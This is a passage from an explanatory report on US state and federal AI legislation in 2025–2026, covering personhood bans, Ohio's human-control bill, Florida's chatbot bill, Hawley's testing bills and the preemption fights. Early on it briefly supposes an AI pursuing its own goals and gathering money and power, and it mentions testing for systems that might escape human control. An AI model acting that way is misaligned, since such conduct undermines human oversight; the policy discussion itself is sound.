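These laws change little now because AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting such rights later. No court challenge to them has succeeded so far. An animal rights group challenged Utah's law in January 2025, and a judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

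A ban on AI personhood could help with control, because a system pursuing its own goals would find it harder to gather money and power if it could not legally own property or run a company. But AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without legal status. It also suggests that a limited legal status might make advanced AI systems safer, because a court could then take money or computing power from one that broke the law, and says it is too early to rule out such a status.

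Claggett's bill covers human control in the most detail. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would require owners to supervise any AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and to report incidents that caused death or serious injury. A company could not avoid liability merely by calling its system "aligned", the researchers' word for AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend. The bill's definition of AI includes superintelligence, but the bill would not prohibit anyone from building it.

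Those duties also attracted most of the opposition. TechNet, which represents leading AI companies, objected that the definition was too broad and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the bill would stop a corporation from blaming its AI agent for harm the corporation caused.

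Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, wants such laws to expire after ten years, or to be reviewed if scientists' understanding of AI minds changes. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. His proposal makes sense if legal status should depend on consciousness. Claggett would see no reason to accept it because, in his view, no discovery about machines could show that they are made in the image of God.

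### Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has argued for human control of AI more forcefully than almost any other Republican in office. He warned of technology that will "supplant us as human beings" and said, "There needs to be a way to pull the plug," according to WUSF (2026), a public radio station in Tampa. News From The States also quoted him warning of an "age of darkness and deceit".

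The bill he supported was much more modest. It would have given parents control over their children's conversations with chatbots, required companies to be open with users and let people sue over some violations. None of those provisions would have given anyone a way to shut down a powerful system. A separate bill dealt with data centres' use of electricity and water.

The Florida Senate passed the chatbot bill 35 to 2 in March 2026, but the House never voted on it. DeSantis then put the subject on the agenda of a special session. On April 28 the Senate passed a new version 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House again refused to consider it.

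The Republican Speaker, Daniel Perez, gave different reasons for refusing. He said nobody had filed a bill before the session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). He also argued that AI policy belonged to the federal government (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*). The White House had contacted him in February to oppose the bill. But he and DeSantis were already at odds, and the House rejected the governor's proposal on vaccine exemptions the same day (WGCU, 2026, *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures*). So the defeat is weak evidence of how Florida Republicans view AI, and the lopsided Senate votes may be a better guide.

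### Children's chatbots and powerful systems

Josh Hawley's bills in the US Senate address both human control and human dignity. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy before release, to be tested for signs that they might escape human control. Hawley had called for this inspection programme at the National Conservatism Conference. A month later the two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human.

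Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee combined many subjects in one proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she described as protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Creators matter in Tennessee because AI can imitate the voices of Nashville's musicians. In her slogan, Blackburn names groups that AI companies might harm but makes no claim about human nature.

In late October 2026, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). States have done much more, and Republican states have acted most readily on chatbots. Idaho's governor signed a chatbot law in the spring, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and Georgia's legislature passed a similar bill. Tennessee enacted a bill on AI companions. As first filed, it would have made it a felony to train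 them in some ways. The final version includes a report to the governor, due in January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's summary.

Some of these laws may be weak. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in six states, including Idaho, Georgia and Nebraska, closely resembled one another. The bills typically require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human and to avoid prompting suicidal thoughts. All but one exempt chatbots that are part of another service. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected.

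The best-known state laws on the most powerful models come from California and New York, which Democrats govern. Both laws require large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Supporters of these laws mostly used the technocratic risk language that conservative campaigners want to replace. Arguments about dignity and human control have not yet led to a comparable law in a Republican state, though the technocratic language might not work in a state like Tennessee.

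### The fight over preemption

Congressional Republicans first tried to stop states from regulating AI in the spring of 2025. The House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected that this would override their states. Blackburn negotiated a compromise, then abandoned it and moved to delete the ban, saying Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections for children and privacy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December.

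Religious and family groups took part in both fights. The Institute for Family Studies polled voters on preemption in June, September and November 2025, and Toscano and Stone report that all three polls found overwhelming opposition to it among voters in both parties. Faith leaders also wrote to Congress in November. These groups gave conservative senators evidence that they could safely oppose the technology companies. But their coalition also included governors, state attorneys general, Steve Bannon and nearly every Democrat, and the ban would probably have failed in the Senate without the religious and family groups.

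In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold federal broadband money and asked his advisers to draft a national law. The order could not cancel state laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump also said that the draft law should leave state child-safety laws alone, which gave legislators a reason to write bills about children.

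In Missouri, State Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, proposed a bill that would deny AI personhood and make the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. Two fellow Republicans stalled it because the threat over broadband made them fear losing almost $90 million for rural internet access, the conservative news site The Daily Signal reported in April 2026. A White House official told Nicola that his bill was too broad and its penalties too steep. Nicola was soon working on the eleventh version. He told the site that he had been elected to "preserve freedom and liberty for the people in Missouri".

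In Tennessee, Ken Yager's bill would have barred AI developers from making misleading statements about major safety risks and required plans to protect children. Yager told the state Senate on April 7 that the White House had called that morning. He offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House" that cut parts of the bill and kept the focus on child safety and reporting. The state House passed a bill on both public safety and child protection that month. The last step listed in LegiScan's *TN HB1898* is the bill's arrival in the Senate on April 20.

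The administration's recommendations for a national law, published in March 2026, included protections for children. A source told The Daily Signal that Hawley and Blackburn wanted stricter standards than House Republicans did. The dispute was still unresolved in late October. States kept passing laws despite Trump's warnings, and Congress had neither overridden those laws nor set national rules.

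### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) treated DeSantis's campaign as a sign of how Republicans might talk about AI before the November elections. DeSantis could not run again, but Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was running for a full term. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier called in September for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. His proposal appealed more to law and order than to dignity.

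AI companies and their investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that target politicians who question AI, Mickle reported in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*. On the other side, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, paid for advertisements supporting Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

Some of the clearest political action came from people with local complaints. Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who support Trump and call themselves "hard-core Republicans", sued to stop a company from building a data centre 300 yards from their home. They also started a campaign to unseat three county officials who had approved the project. Bart Snyder was worried about water, including the pond where he fishes for bass.

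No published study appears to have tested whether advertisements about dignity, faith or human control won votes for Republicans in 2026. Election results can't show this. A Republican who warns about AI and wins in Tennessee might have won without mentioning it, and voters who liked a candidate's stand on chatbots may have cared only about their children. A campaign could find out by sending different advertisements to randomly chosen areas and comparing the results.

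### Why the legislators acted

Legislators may have acted to protect children, defend their states' powers or punish technology companies, and added language about dignity afterwards. The record on chatbots and preemption supports this view. Democratic and Republican states have passed similar chatbot laws, even though politicians in the two parties talk about AI differently. The senators and governors who defeated preemption spoke mostly about children and state authority. In the Institute for Family Studies' experiment on candidates, Trump voters in strongly Republican states turned against preemption without hearing any argument about human dignity.

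The timing in Tennessee is also ambiguous, because the personhood bill dates from February 2025 but the press release in which Pody spoke of God-created life appeared in January 2026. He may have believed this all along, or he may have found it a good way to explain a bill he already supported for other reasons.

Bans on AI personhood and marriage are harder to explain without some belief about human uniqueness, because they protect few children and take no power from the federal government. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by researchers who examined all the bills, lists religious belief as one of the main motives, along with child safety and holding people accountable for harm. It also reports nearly identical wording in several states, so some sponsors may have adopted a ready-made bill without thinking much about its theology.

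Religion and accountability sometimes overlap as motives. Claggett derives his rule about blame from his theology, as did the evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement. A legislator who only wanted to stop companies from avoiding lawsuits could have written the liability rules without the ban on marriage, and TechNet would have opposed them just as strongly.

Dignity language has had its clearest legislative success in laws that put little burden on anyone. Tennessee's AI companies lost no money when the state declared that AI systems are not persons. Hawley's testing bill, by contrast, could keep a company from releasing its best model, and anyone who defends it by appealing to human dignity will be asking Republican senators to vote against the president and some of the richest companies in the country.
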